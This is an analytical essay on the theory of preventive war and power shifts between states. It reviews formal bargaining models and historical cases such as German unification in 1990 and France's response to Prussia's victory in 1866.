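# Whether extremely fast shifts in power make war less likely

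## How a shift in power can cause war, and what its speed might change

A preventive war is an attack meant to stop a rival from becoming stronger later. The idea is at least as old as Thucydides, who traced the Peloponnesian War to the growth of Athenian power and the fear it caused in Sparta. The historian A. J. P. Taylor, cited in *Bargaining over power* (Chadefaux 2011), held that every war between great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. *Declining Power and the Preventive Motivation for War* (Levy 1987) applies the term to everything from a single air strike to all-out war. Israel's attack on an Iraqi nuclear reactor in the early 1980s was preventive in this sense. A preemptive attack, such as Israel's on Egyptian airfields in 1967, is one made in the belief that the other side is about to strike.

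Political scientists have turned the old idea into a formal theory of power shifts, which are changes in what two states could each expect to gain by fighting each other. A shift can come from economic growth, a new weapon, a change of alliances or the capture of a strategic position. The rising state's expected result in a war is improving, and the declining state's is worsening. On the usual reading of the theory, large and rapid shifts are the dangerous ones, because the declining state attacks while it still can.

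The opposite view is that a very fast shift could be safer than a slow one. If the shift takes only months, it may be over before the declining state understands what is happening, and by then the state may have little to gain from fighting and a lot to lose. Both views rest on the same theory but differ over what a state can do in the time it has.

### Why war needs explaining

Fighting kills people, costs money, and destroys part of what the two sides are fighting over. Together they end up with less than they had at the start, so some peaceful division should have left each of them better off than fighting did. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist explanations for war*, showed that such divisions exist under very broad conditions. The puzzle is why rational leaders sometimes fail to agree on one.

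One explanation for war is that states lack information about each other. A state knows more about its own army and resolve than its rival does, and it has reason to misrepresent both, so the rival may offer too little. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, accepts that this happens often but finds that it explains some wars poorly. In the 1930s, Britain and France made growing concessions while they were unsure what would satisfy Hitler. War came as that uncertainty shrank. After Germany occupied the rest of Czechoslovakia, Britain became increasingly confident that it was dealing with a government it was unwilling to satisfy.

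The other answer is the commitment problem: a state cannot bind itself not to use power it will have later, because no authority above states can enforce its promise. Fearon also allowed that states might fight over things that cannot be divided, but Powell argues that these disputes are commitment problems too. Suppose two states would fight over a holy site that only one of them can hold. If they drew lots instead, with the same odds that a war would give them, both would do better on average because they would avoid the war. But neither can trust the other to accept losing the draw.

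### The two-state case

In Powell's model of preventive war, which follows Fearon's, two states bargain over a territory in each of infinitely many periods. The territory is worth 1 per period. If the states fight, the winner holds all of it from then on, but the war destroys a share d of its value. The rising state would win a war today with probability p, and a war in any later period with probability p + D. Both states know all of this.

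At any given moment, the rising state can expect p(1 − d) from a war, so it will refuse any smaller share. Its rival can expect (1 − p)(1 − d), so it will concede up to p(1 − d) + d. The bargaining range is the set of peaceful divisions between these limits, which both states prefer to fighting. Its width is always d, the amount the states save by not fighting, so the range exists whenever d is positive.

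Now suppose the rising state's chance of winning a war goes from 0.3 today to 0.7 tomorrow, and war destroys a fifth of the territory's value, so d = 0.2. Today, both states prefer a peaceful division to war if the rising state's share is between 0.24 and 0.44. Tomorrow, that range is 0.56 to 0.76, so the least the rising state will accept is more than the most its rival would concede today. By fighting at once, the declining state can expect 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 of the territory's original value. If it waits, it can hold at most 0.44 from tomorrow on.

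The rising state would rather make concessions than fight, but the most it can credibly offer is the entire territory for the one period before power shifts. The declining state knows that its rival will soon have both the strength and the motive to take back anything more it promises. Peace therefore depends on whether one period of full control is enough. If the declining state values each period at 0.9 of the one before, war now is worth 5.6 periods of full control to it. The best available peace, with the whole territory now and 0.44 of it in every later period, is worth only 4.96, so it attacks. If it values each period at only 0.7 of the one before, it accepts the offer, because peace is then worth 2.03 and war 1.87.

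For very patient states the one-off gift ceases to matter and the rule becomes short. The declining state attacks if

D(1 − d) > d.

The condition is met when the range moves by more than its width, so that the old and new ranges do not overlap. In the example, the range moves by 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32, and its width is 0.2.

How patient a state is in this model depends partly on the length of a period, which is the time between one chance to act and the next. If the shift takes ten years, the rising state can first offer the declining state ten years of generous terms. If it takes three months, the generous terms last only that long, and even a rather short-sighted government will not give up its future position for them. This is why faster shifts are more dangerous in the standard theory.

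The mechanism also applies well beyond rising states. In *The Inefficient Use of Power*, Powell (2004) derived a general condition under which peaceful bargaining must fail: the amount one side can secure by force rises, from one period to the next, by more than the bargaining surplus, which is what remains after each side receives what it could secure by fighting. He found the same structure in other scholars' models of coups and civil wars. His later article adds the advantage of striking first. A state that keeps negotiating gives that advantage to its rival, which is also a sudden shift in power. With the numbers above, patient states would fight if attacking, rather than being attacked, raised a state's chance of winning by more than 0.25. The same threshold applies to a concession, such as a mountain pass, that immediately makes its new owner stronger.

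A jump of 0.25 in the odds of winning a war is large for the time between one decision and the next. Powell had suggested that differences in economic growth are too small to cause war in this way, though he also thought it extremely hard to find realistic numbers for such a simple model. If he is right, the theory applies best to abrupt changes, such as a country getting its first nuclear weapon, and rather poorly to cases where one economy slowly overtakes another.

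### Slow shifts, and shifts that states bargain away

The same rise from 0.3 to 0.7 looks harmless if it comes in four equal steps.

| Rising state's chance of winning | Least it will accept | Most its rival will concede |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.24 | 0.44 |
| 0.4 | 0.32 | 0.52 |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 0.6 | 0.48 | 0.68 |
| 0.7 | 0.56 | 0.76 |

Each step moves the range by 0.08, far less than its width of 0.2, so each range overlaps with the next. The one-step condition fails every time, which might suggest that slow shifts are safe.

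Krainin (2015), in *Preventive War as a Result of Long-Term Shifts in Power*, analysed shifts that play out over any number of periods and found a condition that implies war in more circumstances than earlier work had shown. Relatively slow shifts can cause preventive war if they persist, and the war may come only after a delay. In the example, a declining state that looks ahead compares war today with the whole future path of peace, which still ends with it holding a share of at most 0.44. The slower pace lets the rising state leave its rival the whole territory for four periods instead of one. If the declining state values each period at 0.9 of the one before, that peace is worth 6.33 against 5.6 for war, and it accepts. At 0.97, the best peace is worth about 16.8 and war about 18.7, so it attacks at the outset, although no single step would have been large enough to provoke it. The declining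 state attacks when this value is above about 0.94 for the four steps, or about 0.79 for the single jump.

In this model, a slower shift makes war less likely, but only up to a point. A slow shift carries its own risk, spread over more years, and anyone who argues that a fast shift would be safer is comparing it with that risk. War may also be delayed, because a declining state that expects a few small losses and then a large one has reason to enjoy its present share for a while and fight shortly before the large loss.

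Chadefaux raises a more basic objection. He asks why the rising state does not give up some of its future strength in advance, if the prospect of that strength is what provokes the attack. In the usual models, states bargain over territory and take their future power as given. In his model, they bargain over both, and each offer names a share of the territory and a share of the military resources that will determine the odds of victory in the next period. War then never happens in equilibrium, no matter how large or rapid the shift would have been.

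States have made bargains of this kind. After the First World War the United States announced that it would build a navy second to none, which alarmed Britain. The two countries then signed the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 with Japan, France and Italy. The treaty limited their fleets and involved destroying fifteen existing ships and eleven unfinished ones. In the eighteenth century the French minister Choiseul kept his navy to two-thirds the size of Britain's to avoid provoking an attack. Chadefaux suspects that many more cases leave no trace, because a government that foresees trouble can quietly decide not to build up. This is plausible but hard to check.

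Chadefaux describes several limits to this remedy. Some kinds of power can't be divided into small amounts. A state cannot acquire half of its first nuclear weapon, for example, so any concession it can make may be either too small to reassure its rival or so large that it leaves the state itself exposed. Knowledge, training and morale are difficult or impossible to hand over, but he considers this less serious than it looks because they mostly multiply the effect of material forces, which a state can reduce. Where wealth and military strength are the same thing, a concession may require a state to give up too much wealth. He doubts that China would slow its economy to reassure its neighbours. In that setting, bargaining can also fail because one side is more patient than the other. The worst case is when the rising state cares little about the future, and so won't make sacrifices now for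 peace later, while the declining state cares about it a great deal.

Time also limits negotiation. His model leaves this out, because in it a transfer of resources takes effect in the same period in which the states agree on it. The naval powers had a few years to notice the race, call a conference and settle on figures. A shift that took a few months would leave little time for any of that, so speed makes it harder to negotiate in time as well as to attack in time.

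### What the theory takes for granted

In all of these models, the declining state can act before the shift is complete. In the preventive-war model described in Powell's 2004 article, it moves first, either making an offer or attacking. It knows how large the shift will be and when it will come, and its attack takes no time to prepare. Later modellers have loosened these assumptions, for example by adding a chance that the attack comes too late, or by letting the rising state hide its investment in weapons.

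Without that early move, the result is different. Suppose the declining state learns of the shift only when its rival's chance of winning has already reached 0.7. A war would now bring it 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 of the territory, while a settlement would bring it between 0.24 and 0.44. The bargaining range has moved but is as wide as before. The declining state has lost a good deal, but it has no reason to fight, because in the model the only reason for war was the fear of a further shift, and that fear has ended. Its rival has presented it with a fait accompli, a change completed before the other side can prevent it, which leaves that side to accept the change or fight to reverse it.

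The case for the safety of fast shifts comes down to three claims.

1. If the declining state cannot recognise the shift, decide what to do and carry it out before the shift is complete, it cannot fight a preventive war against that shift.
2. Once the shift is complete, and neither state expects another, the preventive motive is gone and the two can settle within the new range.
3. If the shift gives the rising state an overwhelming advantage, its rivals will expect so little from war that they accept its terms, and this effect outweighs the extra incentive to attack while the advantage is still on its way.

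The claim about response time is close to a truism, but it is uncertain whether its condition is ever met. Levy notes that a declining state has remedies other than force, including alliances and the renewal of its industry. The less time it has for such remedies, he argues, the more its situation resembles preemption and the greater its incentive for military action. A faster shift therefore gives the state more reason to attack, even as it reduces its ability to do so. A government that knows it has little time may also act on weaker evidence than it would otherwise require.

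The claim about completed change holds in the model because both sides know the new odds, but after a sudden shift they may not. A new weapon may never have been used in combat, and the state that owns it has good reason to exaggerate its power. The declining state may then refuse terms that it would accept if it believed the new odds of 0.7. A fast shift could therefore increase the risk of war caused by poor information, even as it removes the motive for preventive war. Powell also points out that if a state must arm forever to deter a rival, it may prefer one war now to the permanent expense. In 1953 President Eisenhower worried in a letter to his secretary of state that the cost of indefinite deterrence could drive the United States either to war or to some form of dictatorship. He seems to have believed that deterrence would work, but was troubled by the expense, which would remain after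 a completed shift.

In the model, an overwhelming advantage deters the rival once it exists, but the prospect of it can provoke an attack beforehand. If the rising state's chance of winning goes from 0.3 to 0.95 instead of 0.7, its rival can afterwards expect only 0.04 of the territory from a war and will accept nearly any terms. Before the shift, however, the rival faces a range that is about to move by 0.52 instead of 0.32, so it has a stronger reason to attack. Which effect matters more depends on whether the rival has enough time to act, so the claim about deterrence depends heavily on the claim about response time.

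Real governments weigh more than two probabilities. For Levy, the preventive motive depends on how fast and how far leaders expect their state to fall behind, how likely they think a later war is, and how likely they are to win now without unacceptable harm to their state. He also includes their willingness to take risks, the military's influence and how secure they are in office. All of this concerns perceptions, and both sides can be wrong at once. Levy thinks weak states seldom start preventive wars because they have little chance of winning now. Leaders whose state has an enormous lead over a weak but growing opponent feel no immediate threat, so they have less incentive to act. The most likely attacker would then be a state that could still win and whose leaders are already worried enough to attack.

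### A test of timing

Whether a declining state can act in time depends on three periods. Warning time runs from the first credible sign of a coming shift to the start of the shift. The length of the shift runs from its start to its completion. Response time is how long the state needs to recognise the shift, decide what to do and carry out its decision. The state can attack before the shift is complete only if its response time is shorter than the warning time plus the length of the shift.

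Suppose State B is about to deploy a new kind of missile. State A gets its first convincing evidence two months before deployment begins, and deployment takes five months, so A has seven months to act. Its intelligence services need three months to understand the evidence, its government needs two to decide, and its armed forces need four to prepare. That adds up to nine months, so A is two months too late. If the evidence had appeared four months earlier, A would have had eleven months and could have struck with two to spare. If A instead had a plan and forces already in place that cut its military preparations to one month, it could respond in six months, with one to spare. Deployment takes five months in all three cases, and only A's warning time or preparation time changes.

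So the speed of a shift does not by itself determine how much time a state has to respond. A three-month shift that everyone has expected for two years leaves more time than a one-year shift that nobody foresaw. The time a state needs also depends on what its attack has to achieve. Levy has noted elsewhere that even a limited shift in power can trigger a limited preventive strike. A raid on one installation may need far less preparation than the defeat of an army, so a state that could never mobilise for war in time may still manage a raid. Whether the raid would do any good depends on how concentrated the rival's new strength is.

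The test gives an outer limit, because the motive to attack can end before the shift does. In the worked example, a patient state fights only if the rising state's chance of winning still has more than 0.25 to rise. That chance is rising to 0.7, so the motive ends once it reaches 0.45. Suppose that A and B have these odds, and that the odds move evenly over the five months of deployment. A then has reason to strike until just under two months into the deployment, or about four months after the first evidence. A response that takes six months would come before the shift ended but too late to be worth making.

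A declining state's reasons for war depend on when it attacks. In the classic preventive war, it attacks before the shift begins, when its odds are best and it can still prevent the whole loss. During the shift, its odds worsen and the remaining loss shrinks, so the case for war weakens, unless the state has only just understood what is happening. After the shift, an attack can no longer prevent it. The state may still fight to reverse the change, because it does not believe in its rival's new strength, or to prevent the next shift. Only the last of these motives is preventive, and it would mean that the change was less complete than it seemed.

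Historians cannot always identify a preventive war by when the first shot was fired or who moved first. In Levy's account, leaders who start preventive wars want war soon to avoid a worse one later, but they do not always want to be seen starting it. In 1914, German leaders wanted a war to block Russia's rise but still insisted that Russia mobilise first.

A shift that passes without an attack does not always lead to lasting peace either. In Powell's example, the new odds stay fixed forever. Outside the model, a defeated or outpaced state can rebuild its army, find allies or copy the new weapon. It then becomes the rising state, and the state that overtook it has a motive for preventive war. If the loser fights ten years later at odds it likes better, the speed of the original shift only postponed war. Evidence that nobody attacked in time bears directly on the claim about response time,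 but it counts as evidence that speed favours peace only if the peace lasts beyond the point at which the loser could have recovered.

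## A model of alliance formation, and German unification in 1990

Usually nobody knows in advance whether the declining state can act soon enough, which makes the claim about response time hard to apply. *Commitment Problems in Alliance Formation* (Benson and Smith 2021) treats whether the state can act in time as a matter of chance, and its model gives the claim its clearest formal support.

A new alliance can worsen an enemy's prospects in a war as few other events can, but it takes time to form. Governments have to negotiate and ratify a treaty, and armies with different equipment and command structures have to learn to fight together. The enemy often sees this coming and could attack before the allies are ready, but it hardly ever does. Benson and Smith found little evidence, among the wars of 1817 to 2007, of any that began as strikes against a coming alliance. In 1949, for example,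 the United States knew that the Soviet Union would probably offer communist China a treaty. The Truman administration decided against using force to stop it, and the Soviet Union and China signed the treaty in February 1950.

### One round of the model

The model has three states. A protégé disputes a prize with a target, and a defender shares the protégé's interest in the outcome. The protégé and defender are the rising side, and the target is the declining state. Each round has four steps.

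1. The defender decides whether to offer an alliance, and the protégé decides whether to join. Trying costs each of them something.
2. If both agree, the alliance comes into force in that round with probability r. If it does not, they can try again in the next round.
3. The protégé proposes a division of the prize for this round.
4. The target accepts, or it fights. A war settles the dispute for good, and if the alliance is not yet in force, the war prevents it.

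The number r stands for speed. The allies need ten rounds on average when r = 0.1 and two when r = 0.5.

Once the alliance is in force, the target can expect less from a war, now and in every later round. The protégé offers the target exactly what it would expect from a war, and the target accepts. If an attempt to form the alliance fails, the target still has its old, better prospects in a war, but it knows that the would-be allies will try again, and it may decide to attack at this point.

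### Why the risk is highest at middling speed

An example with invented numbers shows how the target decides. The whole prize is worth 1, and a war would bring the target 0.5 before the alliance and 0.2 after it. The target values each round at 0.9 of the one before, so it gives the present round a tenth of the total weight and all later rounds together nine tenths.

After a failed attempt, the target can fight and secure 0.5. If it waits, the allies try again, and with probability r its position drops from 0.5 to 0.2. Waiting therefore lowers its expected payoff by 0.9 × 0.3 × r, or 0.27r. The protégé can offer at most the entire prize for one round, which is 0.5 more than the target would get from a war. Because one round has a weight of one tenth, this offer adds only 0.05 to the target's payoff. No concession satisfies the target once 0.27r exceeds 0.05, or when r is above about 0.19.

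In general, the target attacks after a failed attempt if

δr(w − w′) > (1 − δ)(1 − w),

where w and w′ are what it expects from a war before and after the alliance, and δ is the value it places on each round relative to the one before. This is close to Powell's condition, with the size of the shift multiplied by the chance that it arrives in the next round.

Below the threshold, the allies concede enough to keep the target from fighting. At r = 0.1, the target needs 0.77 of the prize in every round until the alliance is in force, and it gets 0.2 after that. The allies accept this because they will eventually have their alliance. Above the threshold, the target fights as soon as an attempt to form the alliance fails. The probability of war is therefore 1 − r, the probability that the first attempt fails.

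| Chance that an attempt succeeds (r) | Share the target needs in order to wait | Chance of war |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.77 | 0 |
| 0.15 | 0.91 | 0 |
| 0.20 | 1.04 | 0.8 |
| 0.50 | 1.85 | 0.5 |
| 0.90 | 2.93 | 0.1 |

The faster an alliance forms, the more reason the target has to attack, but the less likely it is to be able to attack in time. At r = 0.9, the target would want almost three times the prize as compensation for waiting. But nine times out of ten, the alliance is in force before the target gets a turn, and by then the target does better to settle for 0.2. Alliances just above the threshold are the dangerous ones, because no payment can persuade the target to wait and it has a better chance of attacking in time than it would against a faster alliance.

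The threshold depends on how much is at stake. If the target could expect to get nothing from a war after the alliance formed, no payment would satisfy it once r exceeded 0.11, and the chance of war just above that point would be almost 0.9.

The model also implies that an alliance is most dangerous before it takes effect and deters war afterwards. Benson and Smith suggest this may help explain why some statistical studies find that alliances prevent wars, while others find a higher risk of war in the years around their formation. They later wrote a book about the period before an alliance takes effect, *The Window Before* (2025).

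### What the allies can choose

At r = 0.2, the allies face an 80% chance of war. In the model, they still try to form an alliance if trying barely reduces their payoffs. Suppose that this reduction is negligible and that each ally would get 0.3 from a war. An attempt then gives each of them 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.40 on average. They would have settled with the target for 0.5 if an alliance had never been possible.

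The allies would gain by giving up the alliance, but they cannot credibly promise to do so. If the target believed them and settled for half, they would do better by trying to form the alliance after all. The target knows this, so it attacks whether or not they hold back in a given round. Here the rising side has its own commitment problem. Benson and Smith note that, for some parameter values, the threat of later punishment could sustain a bargain in which the allies give up the alliance.

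The allies have more control over the terms, which they can set before they start. They could form a weaker alliance. At r = 0.2, one that left the target 0.23 instead of 0.2 would carry no risk of war. They could also form the alliance more slowly. With r just below the threshold, each ally can expect about 0.56, which is more than a faster alliance would give it until r reaches about 0.51. Allies who could choose would therefore slow down a plan with r = 0.4 but gamble on one with r = 0.6, despite its 0.4 chance of war. If all allies chose this way, the highest risk anyone ran would be about 0.49 instead of 0.81. Nobody attempts an alliance whose drawbacks outweigh its benefits.

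Benson and Smith cite NATO's Membership Action Plan as a way to slow the formation of an alliance. Candidates have to meet a list of requirements, which stretches their entry over years.

This makes the rarity of such wars hard to interpret. Alliances may escape attack because they form quickly, because the allies weaken or delay them, because the allies pay the target, or because the target never thought a war worthwhile. Speed cannot explain every case. Russia opposed NATO's expansion for most of the 1990s and had plenty of time to act, but it did not use force to stop Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic from joining in 1999.

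### If the target can strike first

The allies in this model have a large advantage because they always make their first attempt before the target's first turn. If the target instead learns of the plan one round earlier, it can accept an offer or fight before the first attempt. It is then in the same position as after a failed attempt, since its prospects are unchanged and an attempt is coming. The threshold is still 0.19, but war is now certain above it, so at r = 0.9 the chance of war rises from 0.1 to 1.

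Benson and Smith do not analyse this variant, but their formulas imply that with one round of warning, the risk of war no longer peaks at middling speed. Faster shifts are instead more dangerous, as in the standard theory. This matters a great deal for the claim about response time, since very fast alliances are safe only because the target has no warning.

The length of a round has a similar effect. A round is the time the target needs before it can respond, so r depends on the target's speed as well as the allies'. Suppose the allies have an even chance of finishing within one round, which makes the chance of war 0.5. If the target halves its response time, the allies' chance per round falls to about 0.29, since two of the shorter rounds together still give an even chance. The threshold also falls, to about 0.09, because each payment covers a shorter time. The chance of war rises to 0.71,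 although the alliance forms at the same speed as before.

The model also assumes that the target sees every attempt to form an alliance. Benson and Smith nevertheless discuss secrecy as a way of getting an alliance into force before an enemy can respond, and treat a secret alliance as one with r close to 1. Their example is the Franco-Russian alliance of 1894, which was aimed at Germany. The negotiations took almost three years, but because France and Russia put the alliance into force secretly, Germany had little time to do anything about it.

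A war in the model also blocks the alliance. This assumption is reasonable because states are reluctant to take on an ally that is already fighting. A study of enlargement that NATO commissioned in 1994 stressed that candidates should first resolve their territorial disputes. But an attack does not always prevent an alliance. In September 1954, communist China shelled Quemoy and other islands held by the Nationalist government on Taiwan. Many scholars believe it was trying to prevent a defence treaty between Taiwan and the United States. Two months earlier, the party leadership had named breaking up that treaty as its central task. The attempt failed. Benson and Smith say their results need only the weaker assumption that war blocks the alliance with some probability or reduces its benefits. A government that expects to fail has less reason to attack.

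In this model, only the target can start a war before the alliance is in force. *Fighting to Be Friends* describes a different danger in the same period, when a state that wants a powerful patron may have to prove that it would be a reliable ally. One way to do so is to take a hard line with the patron's rivals, even to the point of war, and the article gives China's intervention in Korea as an example. Wars of this kind would not depend on the target's response time.

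### Stalling for time

A rising state that cannot move quickly may try to keep its rival talking until the shift is complete. *The Politics of Delay in Crisis Negotiation* (Dong 2023) examines when this works. Negotiations also stall for innocent reasons, such as illness, bad communications or a crisis at home. A state whose rival keeps postponing meetings would want to attack if the rival is using the time to grow stronger, and to avoid war if it is not.

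In Dong's model, one state may be rising or static, and only it knows which. A rising state gains strength if the talks stall. A static state wants to settle now, but an accident may cause a delay. The other state sees the delay and decides whether to wait or fight. In Dong's numerical example, accidents cause a delay 45 per cent of the time. Suppose the rising state's expected result in a war would go from 0.35 to 0.8 with those numbers.

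If the other state can tell a deliberate delay from an accident, it tolerates accidents as long as it thinks the chance that its rival is rising is below 0.44, and it attacks after deliberate stalling often enough to discourage it. If it cannot tell them apart, a rising state can pass off stalling as an accident. When the other state initially puts the chance that its rival is rising below about 0.26, it assumes that the delay is probably innocent and waits, so the rise goes through without a war. Between 0.26 and 0.44, it attacks after a delay, and may attack a static state whose delay was accidental. Uncertainty about the cause of a delay therefore protects a rising state that nobody suspects, but makes war more likely when there is already some suspicion.

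This protection weakens over time. In a longer version of the model, where the rise takes an unpredictable number of rounds, each delay increases the other state's suspicion, provided that accidents are rare enough. Suppose again that accidents cause a delay 45 per cent of the time, that the rise has a one-in-five chance of being complete in any round, and that the other state initially sees a 10 per cent chance that its rival is rising. Its estimate increases to 16 per cent after one delay, 26 after two, 38 after three and 53 after four. If it attacks once it thinks its rival is more likely rising than not, the rival has about four rounds, which gives it a 59 per cent chance of finishing in time. A shift that needed only one round would be complete well before suspicion reached that level.

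Dong compares two negotiations that involved Japan. In January 1915, Japan presented China with the Twenty-One Demands, which would have given Japan control over much of the Chinese government's work. China's foreign minister, Lu Tseng-Tsiang, cited poor health and a full schedule to get the Japanese to meet three times a week rather than daily. His staff then spent about an hour of each three-hour meeting serving tea and cigarettes. Meanwhile, Chinese diplomats leaked the demands to Britain and the United States. By early May, both governments wanted Japan to drop the harshest group of demands, and Japan scaled back its demands. Japanese leaders had not expected China to find outside support while Europe was at war, so they saw little danger in waiting.

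Japanese leaders had been more suspicious of Russia in 1903. Talks over Manchuria and Korea began that August. Russia took 52 days to make its first counter-proposal and about six weeks to make its second. Its diplomats blamed the delays on the emperor's holiday, the empress's illness and the need to consult the viceroy in the Far East. Meanwhile, Russia was building railways and bases in the region. In January 1904 Japanese politicians agreed that Russia was stalling to build up its forces, and in February Japan went to war.

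Japan tolerated about six months of delay and could still attack in time, because Russia's build-up needed years. China needed only a few months. But the comparison does not isolate the effect of speed, because the expected shifts also differed in kind. Japan feared that Russian armies would come to dominate Manchuria, while China gained diplomatic support.

### German unification

The Berlin Wall opened in November 1989, and within a year Germany had united inside NATO. West Germany had belonged to the alliance since 1955, so the governments had to settle in 1990 whether NATO's protection would extend to East Germany, a member of the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact. In February, the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev indicated that a united Germany in NATO was incompatible with Soviet aims. The Soviet Union had roughly 400,000 troops in East Germany, and Gorbachev repeatedly resisted military officials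 who were pushing for action.

Benson and Smith use German unification in 1990 to illustrate how allies can avoid provoking a target. In their account, the United States is the defender, West Germany the protégé and the Soviet Union the target.

The allies made the change smaller. The United States offered "nine assurances", which included limits on NATO troops in the east and on the placement of nuclear weapons in Germany, and the West German chancellor, Helmut Kohl, agreed to cap the German armed forces at 370,000. The allies also made the change slower by giving Soviet troops a relaxed timetable for leaving. President George H. W. Bush had suggested early in the talks that Kohl's "deep pockets" might be useful, and West Germany also provided the Soviet Union with substantial loans. In July 1990, *The Economist* printed a cartoon of Gorbachev holding open a door marked NATO for Kohl, with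 a bag of German marks in his other hand.

The Soviet Union had months of warning and a large army already in place, so it could have responded almost at once. Even without an attack, a refusal to withdraw could have had disastrous consequences. The case therefore does not support the claim about response time. If the case fits the model at all, it falls below the threshold, where the allies keep the shift small and slow enough for a payment to work.

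The contribution of the payment itself is harder to judge. In the model, the limits and the loans depend on each other, because a smaller and slower shift needs less compensation, and no loan would be large enough for a shift above the threshold. Benson and Smith cite Gorbachev's memoirs on the importance of the limits, and later historians on the widespread belief that the loans were decisive. These sources are good evidence that he wanted both, but weaker evidence that he would have used force without them.

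He may have expected little from force, as his resistance to the military officials suggests. In the illustration above, suppose that war would have given the target 0.3 instead of 0.5 before the alliance, and still 0.2 afterwards. The threshold then rises from 0.19 to 0.78. At r = 0.1, the target would need 0.39 of the prize in each round instead of 0.77. A government in that position might accept quite a fast shift for modest compensation, and to outsiders it would look much like a government that had been persuaded not to fight.

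The terms also differed in how much trust they required. A loan is useful as soon as the money arrives, but a limit on troops is a promise that the stronger side might later break. While Soviet soldiers remained in Germany, Moscow had some means of holding the allies to the deal. A slow withdrawal may have made the deal easier to accept for that reason too, although the model does not include it. The Soviet Union broke up at the end of 1991, before the withdrawal was complete, so nobody can know whether a Soviet government that had recovered its strength would have continued to accept the settlement.

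Benson and Smith contrast 1990 with Georgia in 2008. Georgia had been moving slowly towards NATO since 2003. At a summit in Bucharest in April 2008, George W. Bush pressed for a Membership Action Plan for Georgia, but the German and French leaders were reluctant. NATO's secretary general nevertheless confirmed for the first time that Georgia would eventually join, and said the allies would revisit the matter in December. In August, Georgia sent troops into the breakaway region of South Ossetia, and Russia invaded. The fighting lasted nine days and killed more than 300 people.

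On their reading, the summit suddenly sped up the coming shift, and Russia attacked to block it. They point to Russian warnings at the time of the summit and to a 2011 speech in which President Dmitry Medvedev told troops that Georgia would already have been in NATO if Russia had not acted. But a leader defending a past war has reason to say this. It is also doubtful that membership was close, since two leading NATO members objected and the separatist conflicts were unresolved. The change was that NATO had announced the shift in advance. This warned Russia without protecting Georgia. Nobody had offered Russia compensation, and Georgia was still not a member twelve years later.

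## France and the Prussian victory of 1866

In the summer of 1866, Prussia defeated Austria in about six weeks and took control of northern Germany. Unlike the Soviet Union in 1990, France did not have months to consider its response or an army already in place. French rulers had profited from a divided Germany since the seventeenth century. The emperor, Napoleon III, stayed out of the war. Once he understood what he had allowed to happen, he could do little about it, and four years later France and Prussia were at war.

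### A long war that France could settle

Napoleon had plenty of warning that a war was coming. Otto von Bismarck, Prussia's chief minister, had visited him at Biarritz in October 1865 to secure French neutrality, according to Weapons and Warfare's *Napoleon III Watches the Rhine*. By early 1866 relations between Prussia and Austria were very tense, according to GHDI, an online archive of German history. In April Bismarck announced plans to reform the German Confederation, a league that included both powers, and fighting began in mid-June.

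The historian Agatha Ramm writes that most observers thought Austria more likely to win the war. Prussia's conscripts served only a short time, and sceptics expected them to fight little better than a national guard against Austria's long-serving troops. Napoleon hoped that an even contest would let him step in as peacemaker. According to Wawro's *The Franco-Prussian War* (2004), he expected the two armies to fight through the winter and into 1867. In a speech at Auxerre, Napoleon had boasted that he would use the war to enlarge France.

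On those assumptions, France lost nothing by staying neutral. A longer war would leave both German powers weaker when Napoleon made his demands, so he stockpiled no supplies for a campaign in 1866. He had months of warning that war was coming but almost no warning of the resulting shift in power.

On 3 July, about a quarter of a million Prussian soldiers under General Helmuth von Moltke defeated the Austrian army near the Bohemian fortress of Königgrätz. Austria lost 44,000 men. It signed a preliminary peace at Nikolsburg on 26 July and the final Peace of Prague on 23 August. Prussia dissolved the German Confederation and annexed Hanover, Schleswig, Holstein, Hesse-Kassel, Nassau and Frankfurt. It united the other northern states in a North German Confederation and took control of their armies and foreign policy.

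In 1860 Prussia had less than half as many inhabitants as France. The new Confederation had 30 million to France's 38 million, and the Prussian army grew from ten corps to seventeen. Some of this change predated the battle, since Prussia had been gaining on France in population for decades and its army was already much better than outsiders believed. French leaders therefore had to correct their estimate of Prussia's existing strength just as that strength was about to increase.

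### Recognition, decision and action

French leaders understood the outcome within days. Wawro describes the cabinet as stunned and eager for immediate counter-measures. Empress Eugénie told the Prussian ambassador that with such a fast-moving neighbour, "I will go to sleep French and wake up Prussian." On 20 July, six days before the preliminary peace, one of Napoleon's advisers warned him that new forces gathering around a country can reduce its power even if it loses nothing itself.

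The decision took longer because influential people wanted to act. The opening chapter of a history of the 1870 war, *From Nikolsburg to Ems*, names Canrobert and Bourbaki among the senior officers who expected or pressed for military steps. The Austrian ambassador, Richard Metternich, urged Napoleon to station an army of observation on the frontier. The foreign minister, Drouyn de Lhuys, hoped that Prussia would pay for French neutrality with territory.

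Wawro also lists Eugène Rouher, the minister of state, and Adolphe Thiers, a usually moderate member of the opposition, among those who wanted to attack Prussia and seize its western cities. His evidence for both men comes from Austrian reports, one of them sent from Paris the day after the battle. Austria badly needed French help, so its agents had reason to make the French war party sound strong.

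Napoleon refused. He told the British ambassador, Lord Cowley, that an army of observation would not overawe anyone. The Germans would demand to know what it was for, and war would follow. He said he was "not prepared for war, nor could he be under two months." Prussia's military attaché in Paris, Colonel von Loë, had been saying much the same before the 1866 war began, which suggests that Napoleon was not just making an excuse. Moltke agreed with Loë, and their view gave Bismarck the confidence to dismiss French demands.

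Historians and participants give very different figures for how many troops France had ready. Wawro counts barely 100,000 fit for immediate war, against a Prussian army three times as large. About another 100,000 were abroad, with 63,000 in Algeria, 28,000 in Mexico and the rest in Rome and Indochina. Infantry companies at home were at less than half their usual strength. The whole army had 390,000 men in 1866, including non-combatants, according to Weapons and Warfare.

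The war minister, Marshal Randon, claimed at the end of the year that France had been ready. He wrote that by calling up the reserves it could have had 450,000 men under arms in a month, not counting the forces in Africa, Mexico and Rome. He argued that no state could put 400,000 fully equipped men on its frontier overnight, because no budget would cover such an army in peacetime. Max Jähns, in *Frankreich und die allgemeine Wehrpflicht*, an 1872 German account of French conscription, called Randon's figures self-deception. Neither man was impartial, since Randon was defending himself against the charge that his neglect had kept Napoleon from acting, and Jähns was writing just after a German victory.

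The mobilisation of 1870 suggests that Randon was too optimistic. That July, Marshal Le Bœuf, by then war minister, promised the emperor 350,000 men on the frontier within a fortnight of the order to mobilise. France had spent part of the four years since 1866 improving its army, but by 1 August it had assembled only 262,000 men, according to Weapons and Warfare.

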